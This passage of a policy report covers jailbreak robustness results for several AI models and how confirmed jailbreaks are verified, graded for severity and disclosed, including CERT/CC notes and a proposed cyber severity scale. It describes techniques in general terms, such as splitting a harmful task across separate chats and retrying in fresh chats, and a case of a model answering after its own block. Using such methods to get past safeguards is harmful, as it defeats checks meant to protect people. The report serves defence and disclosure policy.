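| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random | Requests answered in ten plain tries |
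|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 of 360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 of 360 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 | 1 of 360 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 | 0 of 360 |

Retries can't explain the universal jailbreaks, because even Grok answered only about 4% of the requests in ten plain tries. The difference between the two weaker and the two stronger models is also far too large to be due to chance.

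Reported costs need more careful reading. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the full report shows no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the total cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

The figure of more than $14,000 comes from a different calculation, which applies the rule for zero successes to an attacker who screens attacks cheaply and stops after confirming one. This attacker would pay $102 to $206 for a universal jailbreak on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. The models stay in the same order, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures. The report gives the same lower limit of about $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search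 also found nothing, so that limit can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is stronger than Grok in biology.

An automated system marked the answers. Five members of FAR.AI's own team checked 600 of them by hand. They then blindly re-marked the 84 where the human and automated marks differed, and changed 18 of the human marks. Judged by the final human marks, the system had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes.

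If those error rates applied everywhere, an attack that truly worked on 80% of requests would have a reported success rate of about 62%, too low to count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher than reported. The hand-marked answers from Claude and GPT models came from earlier versions and included no real successes, so the check can't show how many successes the system would miss for those companies' models.

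Timm and colleagues also list limits on what the leaderboard covers. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, although these can be more effective against strong safeguards. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate or gave real uplift, and they calculated costs for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Each attack took place within one conversation, so the results don't measure the effect of splitting a task over several chats.

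Many universal jailbreaks could exist even if a test finds none. If none turns up in 1,000 random attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol if the random sample was representative. FAR.AI offers an unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, so other teams can examine the results without making the attacks public.

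## How confirmed jailbreaks are graded and reported

Once a second team has repeated a jailbreak, someone has to decide how serious it is and who should hear about it. Software security has an established process for this, but it fits jailbreaks badly. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the maker or to a coordinator, both sides keep quiet while the maker writes a patch, and the coordinator then publishes an advisory. The flaw usually gets a catalogue number (a CVE ID) and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

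### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary software flaw

A jailbreak may work in one chat and fail in the next, whereas a software flaw usually behaves the same way in every copy of the affected version. A coordinator who tries a reported jailbreak five times without success therefore can't conclude that the reporter was wrong. CSET's *Securing AI*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, observes that defenders can confirm an ordinary software flaw without exploiting it, but that this seems less true of machine-learning systems. It therefore recommends that disclosures try harder to include working exploits. The best evidence for a jailbreak report is often also the most dangerous part to publish, because it is text that anyone can paste into a chat.

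The version of a model that was jailbroken can also be hard to identify, because an AI company can change a hosted model's classifiers or standing instructions without telling anyone, whereas installed software stays the same until the user updates it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the reporting systems have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

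A jailbreak may also have no specific flaw to patch, because no single line of code makes a model refuse. More training or a new classifier can make one technique fail more often while leaving the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic concedes that software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes defining a flaw more widely, as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, with an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. The definition would cover a jailbreak that involves no faulty code. Task splitting would still be hard to adjudicate, because each answer may be what the designers intended, and the adjudicators would have to judge a combined result that the model never produced.

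### What CERT/CC's notes establish

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988 and has also published notes on jailbreaks. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) followed a report from the researcher Dave Kuszmar, who had already tried and failed to reach OpenAI directly, according to SC Media. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later.

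CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed their prompt, told them the prompt violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Reproduction by an outside organisation is much better evidence than a screenshot. The result also shows that a user may still get an answer after a visible block. But CERT/CC's note gives no success rate, and although it states that OpenAI has mitigated the problem, it doesn't describe the change or any later test of it.

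The machine-readable version that CERT/CC reissued in July 2026 has a CERT/CC identifier but no CVE ID, and its list of affected products is empty. A company that automatically checks its software against such records would find nothing to match.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one technique and seven affected by another, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Almost the same wording worked on all of them, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on many services. It did not say how often they worked on each service.

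The usual categories fit the companies' replies poorly. CERT/CC lists six of the seven companies it contacted as "Unknown" and prints no statement from them, although it says in the same note that various vendors have commented and changed their services. It lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first technique, yet also names DeepSeek's service among those affected. DeepSeek hadn't denied that the technique worked but had called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", so its status reflects a disagreement about definitions.

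Both notes describe techniques that work within one conversation. They are evidence that a neutral body can confirm and publicise a jailbreak, but they provide no evidence about the effect of using separate instances.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers, but only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless, or sometimes for an ambiguous request just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. On 30 June, it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

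These categories are useful shorthand, but they don't measure how much an attacker gains. A narrow jailbreak that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software could do more damage than a universal one that yields only textbook material. Anthropic also sets no numerical threshold for "universal", while FAR.AI sets its threshold at three quarters of requests in a domain.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

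After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a finer scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as severe as the one below it. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
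|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Output that other tools or weaker models can match |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on | Many targets or types of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models a working attack takes | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
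| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps |

The first and third axes concern different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on how useful the output is to someone who knows hacking, so it falls if an expert has to pick the few useful answers out of many bad ones. Ease of weaponization depends on how much prompting skill an attacker needs once they know the technique.

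The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which graders may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: one output is dangerous enough by itself, no quick fix exists, or the jailbreak is materially worse when combined with other findings. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, would have provided a substantial capability gain. A jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today provides no gain, because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that the graders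 used for comparison.

The rule prevents people from treating a textbook answer as an emergency. But if a company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of stricter models will get lower grades even though attackers are better off than before. Graders must also decide whether a jailbroken rival model counts as an existing tool. FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in most of the domains it tested. If those jailbreaks make Grok's forbidden answers "widely available", a jailbreak of Fable 5 must produce something better than Grok can to be graded above CJS-0.

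The grade also depends on what the testers tried. Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, but a more ambitious test of the same technique might have led to a higher grade.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's response to Anthropic's first outline, objects that the companies drafting the scale also make the models it will grade. It would prefer that an independent body run the scale, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author helped found that scoring project, so he has a stake in the recommendation, but the objection doesn't depend on his stake.

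Resilient Cyber also warns against repeating a mistake organisations made with CVSS, which was using its scores to decide what to fix first. A base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a serious danger in an AI agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic's later, fuller draft still has no axis for where the model is used, and Anthropic continues to call it an early draft.

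The CJS scale measures breadth by the number of tasks, not the number of models a technique defeats, so a technique that works against eight companies' services can get the same score as one that works against a single service. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme from a company that sells jailbreak testing, makes the number of models affected, or "blast radius," one of its main criteria. CERT/CC treated the number of models affected as the main reason for concern in its second note.

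### Grading a split task

Suppose a tester gets working attack code by splitting the job across five chats, and a second team confirms the result. Two competent graders could still assign very different levels, because each has to decide what counts as "the technique".

If the technique is the general idea of splitting tasks, it has been public since researchers described it in 2023, and it applies to many tasks, though adapting it to a new one takes work. If the technique is this tester's particular division of this particular job, it may score zero for breadth. Perhaps nobody else knows that division, but an attacker who had it could use it immediately. A careless grader could combine the breadth of the general idea with the ease of using the finished plan, and assign a level that neither deserves. A program that plans the parts, sends them and combines the answers would be both broad and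 easy to use. The software behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did much of this.

Capability gain is harder to judge. A user who planned the parts and repaired the combined code supplied some of the expertise, which lowers the score. The weaker model may also have been able to do the job alone. In the previous section's worked example, the results were too close to settle whether it could. One grader might stop at CJS-0 while another continued to the other three axes, and the data would support either decision.

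If the service openly answers each of the five parts, a grader could argue that the user already had access to everything and the jailbreak unlocked nothing. Another could reply that the safeguards exist to prevent the combined result. The second view seems better to me because attackers use the finished product, but it requires graders to score the whole operation rather than a model's answers. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk this way.

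Anthropic's reasons for raising a level would probably matter here. The composition argument implies that a stateless defence can't stop splitting without refusing honest users, so graders could fairly say there is no quick fix.

Repeating a request in fresh chats would receive the highest score for discoverability because the method is widely known. In its June outline, Anthropic gives a low score for ease when a jailbreak needs many retries. But the ease score measures human effort, and sending fifty requests with a script takes a person little more effort than sending one.

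The scale focuses on cyberattacks, so many jailbreaks can't be graded on it. It measures capability gain against tools such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit collections, which have no obvious equivalent in biology. The biology questions that Brown and colleagues split would get no grade, and neither would a split task in fraud or political surveillance.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests four axes for grading jailbreaks on any subject. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works for a single reply, a conversation or a long job by an AI agent. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. CNAS doesn't explain how to combine the four into a single level. The depth axis also poorly fits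 tasks split across separate chats, since five short chats would count as shallow even if together they produced the results of a long project.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A researcher with a confirmed jailbreak may have no dedicated way to report it to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

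OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants need the company's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to reveal a jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves, under criteria they don't publish, and have a reason to grade them low because they like to advertise how well their safeguards held up.

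Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure over Fable 5, not to the severity of the risks. They may be right, but the difference could also exist because companies can patch software flaws once they are found, whereas a recipe for a weapon remains dangerous after the model stops giving it out.

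Their proposed terms allow for this. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Companies would publish their grading criteria, and an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself, so both could benefit from better-paid reporting. Kuszmar tried and failed to contact OpenAI, which suggests that other researchers face the problem too.

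According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's programme for AI flaws covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs reports of prohibited content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason for leaving jailbreaks out, which is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could flag a response but couldn't describe the method that had produced it or follow up their report.

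They also dispute that fixes take so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's response to Amazon partly supports them, since it had a new classifier ready within three weeks, though the classifier also blocked more harmless requests. Google's argument is stronger for task splitting, because the weakness comes from judging requests separately and a few examples would not remove it. Even so, a slow fix is a poor reason to have no way of receiving the details.

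### Proposals for a shared system

CNAS wants the US government to take charge of serious cases. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models and grade it. The grade would determine the response, which could range from a patch to identity checks or, at the extreme, an end to public access.

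An outside body would then repeat the finding before anyone acts on it, which did not happen in June. But CNAS would also have the government authorise public disclosure, so officials could keep an embarrassing or inconvenient result secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would notify governments and all affected developers at the same time, give the developers a limited period to fix the problem, and then help the researcher publish. It would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long companies took to fix them, figures that nobody outside the companies can compile now.

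*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for common reporting systems and better protection for outside researchers. In July 2026, a group that included Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free online form that turns one description of a flaw into a standard report for several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. The group also surveyed twelve existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields, and found that only three accepted anonymous reports.

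FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) state in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For any other organisation, users must download the report and send it themselves. CERT/CC is a planned recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review the reports, contact affected companies where warranted, and be able to issue CVE IDs. The record of CERT/CC's January 2025 jailbreak note has no CVE ID.

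Sending one report to several companies would be especially useful when a user has split a task between those companies' models, because each company could otherwise truthfully reply that its own model had answered an ordinary question.
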